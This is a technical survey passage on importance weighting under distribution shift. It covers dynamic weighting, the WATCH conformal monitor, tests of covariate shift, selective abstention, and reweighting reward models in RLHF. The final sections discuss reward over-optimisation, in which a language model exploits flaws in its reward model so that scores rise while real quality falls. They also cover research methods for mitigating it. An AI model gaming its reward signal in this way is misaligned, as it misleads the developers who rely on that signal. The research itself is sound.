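*Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) describes a further problem with weighting complex images, which it calls a circular dependency. Estimating good weights requires good features, which normally come from a trained network, but training that network properly requires the weights. Features taken from a network trained without weights are biased towards the training data.

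Fang and colleagues' solution, dynamic importance weighting, updates the weights and the network in turn. It needs a small labelled sample from deployment and processes each small batch of data as follows.

1. Compute the current network's loss on each training image in the batch and on a batch of the labelled deployment images.
2. Use kernel mean matching to weight the training images so that their losses are distributed like the deployment losses.
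3. Update the network with the weighted training loss.

The labels let the method estimate the ratio of the joint distributions of inputs and labels, q(x, y)/p(x, y), so it can also handle concept shift. In the main experiments, the shift consisted of wrong training labels, and 1,000 correctly labelled images served as the deployment data. The table shows test accuracy when 40% of the training labels were wrong.

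| Weights from kernel mean matching on | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 44.3% | 10.6% |
| Losses of a network trained beforehand | 76.4% | 47.4% |
| Losses of the current network | 80.4% | 53.7% |

The method gave most mislabelled images weights close to zero. This effectively removes them from training, which changes what a network learns even if it can fit all the remaining images.

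Class weights made much less difference. Fang and colleagues also trained a network on small pictures of clothing in which two of the ten classes were 100 or 200 times rarer than the others. The test data contained equal numbers of each class, so they knew the exact weights.

| Weights | Accuracy, 100 times rarer | Accuracy, 200 times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 79.1% |
| True class weights | 83.3% | 80.2% |
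| Dynamic weights | 84.0% | 81.4% |

The standard deviation across five runs was between 1 and 2 points, so the true weights made no clear difference, even though the weights for the rare classes were about 100 or 200 times as large as the others. This result agrees with Byrd and Lipton's and can't be due to errors in estimating the ratio.

The original method solves a full kernel mean matching problem for every batch, which is too slow for large data sets. In *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead improve the previous weights with one gradient step per batch, which cuts training time on ImageNet (1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes) by over 95%. With 40% of the training labels wrong and 20,000 correctly labelled images as a guide, a version based on KLIEP raised accuracy from 57.7% to 65.9%.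 Training on the 20,000 images alone gave 11.6%. The new method also needs fewer correctly labelled images. On CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels and only 10 correctly labelled images, the KLIEP version reached 86.1%, compared with 61.0% for the original method.

### Pretrained networks

Most of these networks started from random parameters, but developers now often start from a network pretrained on a large general collection. Jiao and colleagues tried both starting points on photographs of ten kinds of object from four sources. They trained on three sources, tested on the fourth, and compared unweighted training with their method, which bases the weights on learned features.

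| Test source | Random start, unweighted | Random start, weighted | Pretrained, unweighted | Pretrained, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 59.2% | 76.6% | 95.8% | 85.9% |
| Caltech | 35.3% | 56.9% | 87.5% | 76.9% |
| Webcam | 52.5% | 67.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| DSLR camera | 71.0% | 87.5% | 91.5% | 100% |

With random initialization, the weighted method outperformed ordinary training on all four sources, by 15 to 22 points. Pretraining improved ordinary training by 20 to 52 points, and with pretraining the weighted method did worse than ordinary training on three of the four sources.

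Besides using different weights, Jiao and colleagues' method trains its features with a different objective, which may have damaged the pretrained ones. A comparison on the same photographs better isolates the effect of the weights. With Jiao and colleagues' learned features, weighting raised accuracy from 66.7% to 68.9%. Weighting without those features gave 37.0%, so the features mattered far more than the weights. Jiao and colleagues add that differences between the four sources may not be pure covariate shift.

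*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) also found that weighting during pretraining had small effects. It studies models that learn a new task from examples in their input, and it weighted simulated pretraining tasks so that unusual ones counted as much as common ones. The weighting had a negligible effect for one family of task distributions and helped a little for another with more extreme tasks, mostly under large shifts.

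### Evaluation and calibration on held-out data

Weights remain useful for evaluation because a network that fits all its training data still makes errors on held-out data. If the photograph classifier fitted every training photograph but kept its earlier error rates on held-out ones, its weighted training error would be zero and its weighted held-out error would still be 24%.

Weighted cross-validation is one way to choose the L2 penalty or decide when to stop training. The developer trains several versions of the network and keeps the one with the lowest weighted held-out error. Kimura and Hino show that weighted leave-one-out cross-validation is almost unbiased under covariate shift if the weights are correct. They also cite experiments by Kouw and Loog (2016) in which weighted estimates consistently understated the deployment error.

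Weights can also matter for calibrating a network's confidence. Suppose the photograph classifier reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right on 90% of held-out training photographs. An unweighted check then finds nothing to correct. A weighted check gives 76%, the classifier's accuracy in deployment, and the developer can lower the reported confidence to match. A single correction for all photographs is too simple to be right for each type, so the weights change it, as they changed the straight line. If the developer corrected day, dusk and night photographs separately, the confidences would match the accuracy on each type (95%, 90% and 60%) with or without weights.

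## WATCH: a monitor that reweights first and raises an alarm if that fails

Correcting for shift with density ratio weights works only while the weights are accurate and the relation between input and label stays the same. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor that keeps testing both conditions as labelled examples arrive from deployment. When the inputs shift, the monitor first reweights the data, then raises an alarm if the model's errors still don't fit the reweighted data. WATCH builds on conformal prediction, which replaces a model's single prediction with a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

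### Conformal p-values, with and without weights

Conformal prediction needs a calibration set of labelled examples that the developer drew from the training distribution but did not use to fit the model. Each example gets a score for how badly the model predicted it, such as one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The p-value of a new example is the share of examples, including itself, whose scores are at least as large as its own, with ties broken at random. If the new example comes from the same distribution as the calibration set, every rank is equally likely, so the p-value is uniform between 0 and 1. The prediction set contains every candidate label that would give the new example a p-value above 0.1, so it contains the right label 90% of the time.

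Under covariate shift, the ranks are no longer equally likely. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues worked out the correction in 2019, and Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*, give a short derivation. Suppose that 100 examples come from training and one from deployment, but we don't know which one. The likelihood that it is example i is the product of all 101 training densities times w(xᵢ), and only the last factor depends on i. The probability is therefore w(xᵢ) divided by the sum of all 101 weights, and each score should count in proportion to its weight:

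```
p-value = [ Σ wᵢ over larger scores  +  u × Σ wᵢ over equal scores ]  /  Σ wᵢ
```

The sums include the new example, which counts as tied with itself, and u is a random number between 0 and 1. Multiplying all the weights by a constant does not change the result, so the correction for sample sizes is unnecessary here.

For example, a calibration set has 60 day, 30 dusk and 10 night photographs, with weights of 1/3, 1 and 5 per photograph. The model gets three day, three dusk and four night photographs wrong, and its errors have larger scores than its right answers. It also gets a new night photograph wrong, whose score is slightly smaller than those of the other ten errors.

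| Weights | Larger scores | New photograph | Total | p-value if u = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 | 1 | 101 | 10.5/101 = 0.10 |
| Density ratio | 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 5 = 24 | 5 | 105 | 26.5/105 = 0.25 |

With equal weights and a large calibration set, every error gets a p-value below 0.1. Since the model is wrong on 24% of deployment photographs, prediction sets meant to contain the right label 90% of the time contain it only 76% of the time. The density ratio weights spread the p-values of the errors between 0 and 0.24, which restores the 90% coverage. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) note in *KMM-CP* that this guarantee is exact only for the true ratio. With an estimated ratio, it depends on how accurate the estimate is.

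If overlap is poor, even the true ratio gives useless prediction sets. Suppose night photographs make up 0.1% of training and half of deployment. Each then has a weight of 500, and every other photograph has a weight of about 0.5. A calibration set of 100 usually contains no night photographs, in which case a new night photograph has 500/550 = 91% of the total weight. In the cautious version of the method, which always sets u to 1, the new photograph's p-value is at least 0.91 for every candidate label, so the prediction set contains every label.

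### How a stream of p-values becomes an alarm

A betting martingale combines the p-values into a single measure of evidence, the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each p-value before it arrives. A bet on small values multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p, and a bet on large values multiplies it by 0.5 + p. If the p-values are independent and uniform, both factors average 1, so no strategy makes a profit on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches c is then at most 1/c. A monitor that raises an alarm at a wealth of 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. In the photograph example with equal weights, too many p-values fall below 0.1, and a gambler who always bet on small values would typically reach 100 after about 235 photographs. WATCH spreads the money over several strategies that switch between bets. Its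 wealth never falls below 0.2, so it can react quickly even after a long period without a shift.

### The two monitors

WATCH runs two of these martingales side by side.

1. At deployment, the input monitor starts computing p-values from the inputs alone, using a score based on distances to neighbouring inputs. The main monitor computes p-values from the model's errors, with equal weights.
2. If the input monitor's wealth passes a threshold, WATCH freezes the calibration set and starts training a domain classifier to tell earlier inputs from later ones.
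3. WATCH updates the classifier with each new input, converts its probabilities into weights, and uses them for the main monitor's p-values and for the prediction sets.
4. If the main monitor's wealth passes its own threshold, WATCH raises an alarm.

The main monitor needs the label of every deployment example, so its alarm is delayed when labels arrive weeks late, as they did for Uber's models.

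When overlap is poor, a new example can carry so much of the total weight that its prediction set would contain every label. WATCH then sets u to 0, which lowers the p-value. For the night photograph with 91% of the weight, the p-value is then at most 0.09, and a bet on small values multiplies the wealth by at least 1.41. Fourteen such photographs in a row would raise the wealth from 1 to above 100. WATCH can therefore raise an alarm when the weights are exactly right but there is too little calibration data to use them.

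Comparing the two monitors gives a diagnosis:

| Input monitor | Main monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Quiet | No shift |
| Signals | Quiet | Mild covariate shift, corrected by the weights |
| Signals | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to correct |
| Quiet | Alarm | Concept shift |

Prinster and colleagues illustrate these cases with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age. A somewhat younger population is a mild shift, because the training data include many young patients. A population much older than the training population is an extreme shift. A new microbe that is especially dangerous to children causes concept shift, because it changes the risk of sepsis at a given age.

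### Where the diagnosis can mislead

An alarm from the main monitor means that the weights are wrong, that the relation between inputs and labels has changed, or both. If covariate shift and concept shift happen together, both monitors raise alarms, and the table lists only the change in inputs as the cause. In the earlier example where the error on day photographs also rises, the p-values allow for a 24% error rate even with exact weights, but the model's error rate is 29%. A developer who followed the table might collect more night photographs, which would not help.

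The two monitors can also raise an alarm because the domain classifier is too simple. In one simulation by Prinster and colleagues, no straight line could separate the inputs from before and after the shift. WATCH raised an alarm when the classifier was logistic regression, but adapted without raising one when it was a small neural network. The prediction sets contained the right answer more often than before, so the alarm did not mean that they had become unsafe. The gambler can bet on large p-values as well as small ones, so a model that does better than expected can also set off the alarm.

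Timing is another difficulty, because the classifier has few examples just after a shift. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting to Continuous Covariate Shift via Online Density Ratio Estimation*, explain that an estimate from only the latest inputs is noisy, but one from all past inputs is biased if the distribution keeps changing. Their method runs several estimators that use different lengths of history and combines the results. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that a shift can look harmful at first and become correctable once the classifier has more data, but the main monitor may already have raised an alarm by then.

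An input shift that the input monitor misses would look like concept shift. For example, suppose the inputs form two equally spread-out groups, and the input monitor scores each input by its distance to the nearest calibration input. If the mix of groups changes from 50:50 to 90:10, the distribution of these distances stays the same. If the model also errs more in the group that has grown, the main monitor raises an alarm but the input monitor does not.

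Some concept shifts cancel out in the scores. If the error on day photographs rises from 5% to 30% while the error on night photographs falls from 40% to 30%, the overall deployment error can stay the same, and the main monitor may not react.

### The missing assumption

The limit on false alarms requires independent p-values. The first four versions of the WATCH paper stated that weighted p-values are independent for any data distribution, which is false. The fifth version adds an assumption called bag sufficiency, which requires that once we know which values have occurred, their order gives no further information about the next example. Prinster and colleagues found the error when they used the AI model Claude Opus 5 to review the theory.

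Their counterexample consists of three coin tosses, where the third copies the second whenever the first two differ and is otherwise fair. Each p-value is uniform by itself, but a gambler who bets on a small third p-value whenever the second is below 0.5 gains 8.3% on average from that bet, even though the weights are exactly right. A stream in which each example resembles the previous one, such as video frames, can violate the assumption similarly. Independent examples satisfy it, so the correction does not affect the covariate shift test or the experiments.

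Two other approximations matter more in practice. Once WATCH freezes the calibration set, all later p-values depend on the same examples, so they are not independent. The guarantee then requires a set large enough for its scores to match their true distribution. It also requires the true density ratio, so the 1% limit does not cover alarms caused by errors in the estimated weights.

### Experiments on medical spending and corrupted images

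The main test used the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US data set with about 33,000 records and 107 features. Prinster and colleagues used a third of the data to train a small neural network and another third for calibration. They then fed 3,000 test points to the monitors one at a time, and after the 500th they sampled more heavily from younger, better-educated patients. They repeated the test with 200 random seeds.

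After the shift, ordinary 90% prediction intervals contained the true value more than 90% of the time, so the shift did no harm. An unweighted martingale raised an alarm anyway. WATCH narrowed its intervals, kept coverage near 90% and raised no alarm. Tests on bicycle rentals and superconductors gave similar results. These results are averages over the seeds, so they do not show how often individual runs raised an alarm.

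On CIFAR-10 photographs, Prinster and colleagues made some of the images brighter and averaged the results over five runs.

| Brightness corruption | Uncorrupted images | Unweighted martingale | WATCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Quiet | Quiet |
| Level 1 | Over 50% | Alarm | Quiet |
| Level 3 | 40% | – | Reacts, but no alarm |
| Level 5 | 30% | – | Alarm |

This is the desired behavior, with WATCH correcting for smaller shifts and raising an alarm as the shift grows. However, the experimenters had mixed some corrupted images into the calibration data to improve the weights. This guaranteed some overlap, which a developer could achieve only by labelling images from deployment. The strength of the corruption and the share of corrupted images also rose together, so the experiment does not show which caused the alarm. Across all types of corruption, WATCH raised roughly a third as many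 unnecessary alarms as the unweighted martingale.

Prinster and colleagues measured detection speed by altering the labels to create concept shifts and counting the examples between the shift and the alarm. They compared WATCH with a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that tracks how often the prediction intervals miss the right answer. Both methods had a false-alarm limit of 1%.

| Average delay, in examples | WATCH | Unweighted martingale | Loss tracking |
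|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 115.8 | 114.8 | 536.6 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190.0 | 192.4 | 602.5 |
| Superconductors | 173.2 | 169.7 | 802.9 |

This speed likely comes from using p-values, which measure how unusual each error is, whereas loss tracking records only whether the interval missed. The density ratio did not contribute, since the unweighted martingale was just as fast. The advantage also depended on the type of guarantee. When the researchers instead required an average of at least 20,000 examples before a false alarm, the delays were 102 against 111 examples for medical spending, 156 against 154 for bicycle rentals and 143 against 193 for superconductors.

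In a further test on the medical data, the two monitors distinguished mild covariate shift, extreme covariate shift and concept shift. The experimenters created each kind separately, so the results provide little evidence of how the monitors would handle a mixture of them.

### Testing the weights without labels

A developer with a fixed sample can test the weights separately from the relation between inputs and labels. In *Density Ratio Permutation Tests*, Bordino and Berrett (2025) test whether a proposed ratio is correct, using only unlabelled inputs from training and deployment. Their test gives each assignment of the inputs to "training" and "deployment" a probability proportional to the product of the proposed weights of the inputs assigned to deployment, whereas an ordinary permutation test treats all assignments as equally likely. If one day photograph has weight 1/3, one night photograph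 has weight 5, and one of the two is assigned to deployment, it is the night photograph with probability 5/(5 + 1/3) = 0.94.

If the proposed ratio is right, the real assignment should look like one of these random ones. The test compares the real and random assignments using a statistic that measures the distance between the deployment sample and the reweighted training sample. The developer has to estimate the ratio on other data first. The developer could instead discard training inputs until the rest follow the proposed deployment distribution, and then run an ordinary test. In simulations with 250 inputs per sample, this alternative detected wrong ratios less often because it used less data.

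Passing the test does not mean that reweighting will work, because even the true ratio can leave a tiny effective sample size.

### Testing the covariate shift assumption with labels

The same permutation test can check the covariate shift assumption if the developer has labels from both samples. The test then compares labelled pairs, with w(x) as the proposed ratio.

Hu and Lei also need labels from both samples, but they use weighted conformal p-values. Their score is q(y|x)/p(y|x), which measures how much more likely a label is in deployment than in training for the same input. Given enough data and accurate estimates, this score can reveal any change in how labels depend on inputs, while the size of the model's error can miss some changes. They get the estimates from two classifiers, one trained on inputs alone and one on inputs with labels.

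The test compares each of K deployment examples with its own batch of m training examples, so the p-values do not share calibration data as they do in WATCH. Under covariate shift they average 0.5, and otherwise their average is lower. Since a uniform variable has variance 1/12, the test statistic is

```
T = √(12K) × (0.5 − average p-value)
```

With K = 100 and an average of 0.45, T is 1.73, just above the 5% threshold of 1.645.

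Inaccurate weights can make this test reject covariate shift when the assumption holds. In one simulation, Hu and Lei shifted four of five features by one standard deviation each and left the relation between features and label unchanged. With weights from logistic regression and m = 50, the test wrongly rejected covariate shift in 5% to 7% of runs. With weights from a random forest, it wrongly rejected in 22% of runs with 200 deployment examples and in every run with 5,000, because the larger sample gave the test more p-values to detect the errors in the weights. When Hu and Lei used the true weights and kept the random forest only for the score, the false rejection rate fell to about 5%.

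Hu and Lei suggest using the domain classifier's held-out error to judge the quality of the weights. They split 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise by air speed and then removed speed from the inputs. With m = 5, logistic regression gave a median p-value of 0.000 and a classification error of 20%, while a neural network gave 0.413 and 8%. Hu and Lei therefore trusted the network and did not reject covariate shift. But a low classification error does not guarantee calibrated odds or good overlap. Air speed also affects noise, so after its removal, noise may well have depended differently on the remaining inputs in the two groups, and a test with only 76 p-values could have missed that.

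*De-biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing* (Chen and Lei, 2024) makes the test less sensitive to the weights by adding a correction term that cancels the main effect of small errors in the ratio. Bordino and Berrett compared all three tests on diamond prices, with a simulated shift in the diamonds' weight and a sample size of 2,000.

| Test | False rejections, logistic ratio | Power, logistic ratio | False rejections, kernel ratio | Power, kernel ratio |
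|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Lei | 9.3% | 93.0% | 5.0% | 97.3% |
| Chen and Lei | 4.0% | 79.5% | 2.0% | 97.0% |
| Permutation test | 3.5% | 71.5% | 3.0% | 66.5% |

Hu and Lei's test had the highest power but rejected too often when the weights came from a simple logistic regression. The permutation test kept false rejections low with both estimators but detected fewer real changes.

Because these tests depend on the weights, it makes sense to test the weights on unlabelled inputs first. If they pass and a test with labels then rejects, concept shift is a more likely explanation than poor weights. WATCH's main monitor cannot distinguish the two by itself. Hu and Lei similarly recommend using plentiful unlabelled inputs to estimate w and saving the scarce deployment labels for the rest of the test.

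### Abstaining where overlap is poor

When part of the deployment distribution lies outside the training data, WATCH can only raise an alarm about the whole stream. Laghuvarapu and colleagues instead withhold predictions for the inputs without support and reweight for the others. They extend kernel mean matching by giving each deployment input a selection value aⱼ between 0 and 1:

```
minimise    ‖ (1/n_train) Σ wᵢ Φ(xᵢ) − (1/n_deploy) Σ aⱼ Φ(x′ⱼ) ‖²
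subject to  0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ B,   0 ≤ aⱼ ≤ 1,   average of a ≥ τ,
            | average of w − average of a | ≤ ε
```

Here the training inputs come from the calibration set, and τ is the minimum share of deployment inputs to keep. The method keeps the inputs with the largest selection values, runs ordinary kernel mean matching on them, and computes weighted prediction sets.

When the training data contain no night photographs, as in the example, τ = 0.5 gives an exact solution. Day and dusk photographs get a = 1 and weights of 0.3 and 0.9, and night photographs get a = 0. The prediction sets are then valid for day and dusk, and someone else has to classify the night photographs. If night photographs made up 70% of deployment, τ = 0.5 would force the method to keep some of them, so the developer needs some idea of how much of deployment the training data cover.

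Laghuvarapu and colleagues also bound the gap between actual and intended coverage. The first part of the bound measures how far the weighted calibration inputs remain from the selected deployment inputs, and the second shrinks as one over the square root of the effective sample size. The effective sample size must be about 3,900 for the second part alone to fall below 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, so the bound is too loose to guide practice.

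They tested the method on five collections of molecules used in drug discovery. The 15% of molecules least like the rest served as the deployment sample, and the selective method kept half of them. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between actual and intended coverage for intended levels from 50% to 90%.

| Data set | No weights | Domain classifier | Kernel mean matching | Selective version |
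|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES (mutations) | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Tox21 (toxicity) | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| BBB (blood–brain barrier) | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| hERG (heart toxicity) | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| HIV (antiviral activity) | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

The selective version had the smallest gap on all five. Weights from a domain classifier made coverage worse on the HIV data. The selective version's guarantee applies only to the molecules it keeps, so part of its gain may come from leaving out the hardest ones. On the blood–brain barrier data, coverage was still off by 21 points after the method set aside half the molecules.

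## Reweighting reward models as a language model changes

When developers fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), their own training causes the distribution shift, whereas in most of the cases so far it came from outside.

RLHF starts with a language model that has learned to imitate example responses. This first model writes two responses to each of many prompts, and people choose the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives each response a score R. The developer usually assumes that people prefer response a to response b with probability σ(R(a) − R(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so a score difference of 1 means a probability of 73%. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its responses score higher.

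The reward model has learned only from the first language model's responses. As the language model changes, its responses change too, and the reward model becomes less accurate on them. The scores keep rising, but the quality people perceive stagnates or falls. To limit this, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence between the current model and a reference model, usually the first one. It slows the shift but also limits how much the language model can learn.

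Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model with importance weights instead of collecting new preferences. The training inputs are pairs of responses from the first model, and the deployment inputs are pairs from the current one. Covariate shift is a natural assumption because a person's preference between two given texts does not depend on which model wrote them.

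### An exact ratio with very little overlap

Let p(a|s) be the probability that the first model answers prompt s with response a, and q(a|s) the same probability for the current model. The weight of a pair of responses a and b is

```
w = [ q(a|s) × q(b|s) ] / [ p(a|s) × p(b|s) ]
```

The distribution of prompts and the human preferences are the same in the numerator and denominator, so they cancel. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole response, so the developer can calculate w exactly, without a domain classifier or any other estimator.

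The remaining difficulty is the variance of the weights. If the current model makes every token in two 50-token summaries 10% more likely than the first model did, the weight of the pair is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. The first model gives every possible response a nonzero probability, so it formally covers every deployment input, but the responses that the current model typically writes may never occur in the training data.

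Ackermann and colleagues plot results on a scale that extends to a KL divergence of 80 nats between the current and first models. Even a divergence of 20 nats per response means 40 nats per pair. By Chatterjee and Diaconis' rule, reweighting would need about exp(40), or 2 × 10¹⁷, training pairs. The experiments used 278,496, enough for about 12.5 nats per pair. Such a shift is easy to detect, though, because at 20 nats a single response from the current model is typically hundreds of millions of times more likely under that model than under the first.

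The same ratio is relevant to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO can also make a model worse as training goes on. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses importance sampling to counter this. An earlier variant, weighted preference optimisation, multiplies the loss by the current model's probabilities alone. Ackermann and colleagues point out that without the division by p, these weights are correct only if the first model gave every response the same probability.

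### Truncation, flattening and the relative ratio

Developers can make weights less variable in several ways, all of which introduce bias. Truncation lowers every weight above a chosen limit to that limit. Flattening raises each weight to a power η between 0 and 1, as in the earlier example of fitting a straight line to a curve. Developers can also use the relative ratio, the bounded ratio introduced earlier for detecting shift:

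```
q / (αq + (1 − α)p)  =  w / (αw + 1 − α)  ≤  1/α
```

Papers define α in opposite ways. Here it multiplies the deployment density, as in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*. Ackermann and colleagues multiply the training density by α, so their limit is 1/(1 − α). They use α = 0.9, which limits the ratio to 10 but would limit it to 1.11 under the definition used here.

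The shifted normals from before, N(0, 1) for training and N(δ, 1) for deployment, show what each method gives up. With flattened weights,

```
p(x) w(x)^η  ∝  exp(−x²/2 + ηδx)  ∝  density of N(ηδ, 1) at x
```

Flattened weights correct exactly for a smaller shift, ηδ instead of δ. The effective sample size of n examples becomes n × exp(−η²δ²). The table uses δ = 2, so a full correction would give the weighted training data a mean of 2.

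| Weights | Mean of weighted training data | Effective size of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 |
| Flattened, η = 0.001 | 0.002 | 1,000 |
| Flattened, η = 0.5 | 1 | 368 |
| Relative ratio, limit 10 | 1.43 | 207 |
| Truncated at 10 | 1.56 | 154 |
| True ratio | 2 | 18 |

Truncation does better than flattening here. At the same effective size of 154, flattening would bring the mean only to 1.37, because it changes every weight, not just the largest ones.

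When the current language model has diverged far from the first, most of the first model's responses are far less likely under the current one, so most pairs have weights close to zero. Capping the largest weights still leaves those pairs with almost no influence. Flattening the weights also reduces the differences among small ones, so it can keep all the pairs in use.

### Theory for ratios without an upper limit

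Recent theory deals with ratios that are both unbounded and unknown. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* combines two of the methods above. It estimates the relative ratio, truncates the estimate, and converts it back to an ordinary ratio:

```
w = (1 − α)r / (1 − αr),   where r is the relative ratio
```

The truncation is necessary because the conversion magnifies errors in r when the weight is large. With α = 0.5, underestimating r by 0.01 reduces a weight of 5 to 4.8 but a weight of 500 to 142.

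Estimating such a ratio can take far more data than fitting the final model. The theory guarantees a nearly optimal error rate for the weighted regression only with about n^(1 + 1/(2ι)) unlabelled inputs for n labelled examples, where ι measures the smoothness of the relative ratio. Ignoring constants, 1,000 labelled examples require about 32,000 unlabelled inputs if ι = 1, and a million if ι = 0.5, the lowest value the theory allows.

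In *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, Xu, Yu and Huang (2025) prove nearly optimal error rates for neural network estimators when the share of training inputs with a weight above t falls at least exponentially as t grows. Two normal distributions with equal variances and different means do not meet this condition, because their weights have a heavier tail.

The same condition also makes weighting less necessary. If it holds and an unweighted model learns the true relation well on training inputs, the model's deployment error is at most about log n times its training-input error, plus a small extra term. For shifted normals, Xu, Yu and Huang prove a weaker bound, with a factor that still grows more slowly than any power of n.

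They also tested this on simulated data with five features, where the average of w² is 6, so the effective sample size is a sixth of the training set. The table shows the mean squared error in deployment at the lowest of three noise levels.

| Training examples | No weights | True ratio | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 2.08 |
| 3,000 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

Even weighting by the true ratio made the predictions worse, as it did for the noisy quadratic model in the discussion of weighted training. Xu, Yu and Huang warn that this result does not hold in general, since an unweighted model from a restricted class can improve more slowly on deployment data than on training data. Ackermann and colleagues assume such a misspecified case, in which no reward model of the chosen form can reproduce human preferences exactly.

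### Retraining the reward model in rounds

Retraining the reward model after every small change to the language model would take too much computation, so Ackermann and colleagues do it in rounds.

1. Train a reward model on the first model's pairs, without weights.
2. Use it to train the language model on 100,000 newly generated responses.
3. Compute w for each of the original pairs, and train a new reward model on them with damped weights.
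4. Make the current language model the new reference for the KL penalty. Reset the value function, a network that predicts the expected reward, and return to step 2 with the new reward model.

Two rounds include one retraining of the reward model, and three rounds include two.

The main test was summarising Reddit posts. A reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled the training pairs and judged the final summaries in place of people. The table shows how often it rated a model's summary above the data set's reference summary. Pythia and Qwen 2.5 are families of open language models, with sizes given in billions of parameters. The baseline is ordinary RLHF.

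| Language model | Baseline | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |

The Pythia 1B figures are averages over three random seeds, with standard deviations of 2 to 3 points. The other figures come from one seed each. On a chatbot task, three rounds gained only about 3 points over the baseline. When the small language model GPT-4.1 nano replaced the judge for both labelling and evaluation, three rounds raised the win rate on summaries from 57.0% to 70.4%.

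Three rounds took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for the baseline. Each retraining took 52 minutes, including about 10 to compute the weights.

### How much of the gain comes from the weights

The weights in these experiments were almost equal. Ackermann and colleagues used η = 0.001, which turns a log-ratio of 80 into a weight of exp(0.08), or about 1.08, and a log-ratio of −80 into 0.92. Before flattening, they also applied the relative ratio, which is at most 10, so no weight could exceed 10^0.001, or about 1.002. If no log-ratio was below −80, the effective sample size was more than 99% of the number of pairs. With such weights, the new reward model has nearly the same training objective as the old one.

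Ackermann and colleagues suggest that η = 0.001 approximates the geometric mean of the token ratios for responses of 106 tokens. But a pair of such responses has 212 tokens, so the geometric mean would require η = 1/212, or about 0.0047, which is almost five times as large.

Stronger weights did not clearly work better. Two rounds without the relative ratio gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2% for η = 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, compared with 64.4% for the baseline in that test. At η = 0.03, a log-ratio of 80 becomes a weight of 11. Each setting had only one seed, so chance could hide a modest effect. The test also omitted the most informative comparison, η = 0, which would retrain the reward model in the same way without weights.

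A separate test with one seed shows the effect of other parts of the method.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 59.6% |
| Resetting the value function and optimiser only | 60.0% |
| Changing the KL reference only | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Changing the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gave 7.9 of the full method's 12.1 points. The weights may not account for all of the other 4.2 points, because the full method also trains new reward models. Even without weights, a new reward model may have different flaws from the old one, so the language model would no longer gain reward from the flaws it has learned to exploit.

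*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) later tested the change of reference more thoroughly. It kept the original reward model, with no importance weights on its training pairs, and repeatedly reset the reference to the current model. The task and the judge were the same as before.

| KL reference | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
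|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Reset repeatedly | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, resets alone did better than the 73.6% from three rounds of the full method. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because the later one used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and tuned the strength of the penalty. Resets did not help Qwen 2.5 1.5B, for which the full method had gained 9 points. That gain suggests that retraining the reward model can help where resets do not, but it comes from one seed, and the experiment did not separate the effect of the weights from that of retraining.

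Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues offer an explanation that does not involve the density ratio. They argue that language models often exploit a reward model at sharp peaks, where a small change in the response changes the score a lot. Long training between resets tends to lead the language model to flatter regions, where the reward model is more accurate. In one of their runs, the reward model's loss on the language model's current responses fell as training settled after each reset. Weakening the KL penalty alone did not give the same benefit. Resets may therefore work by steering the language model towards responses that the reward model scores accurately, whereas importance weights are meant to adapt the reward model to the language model.

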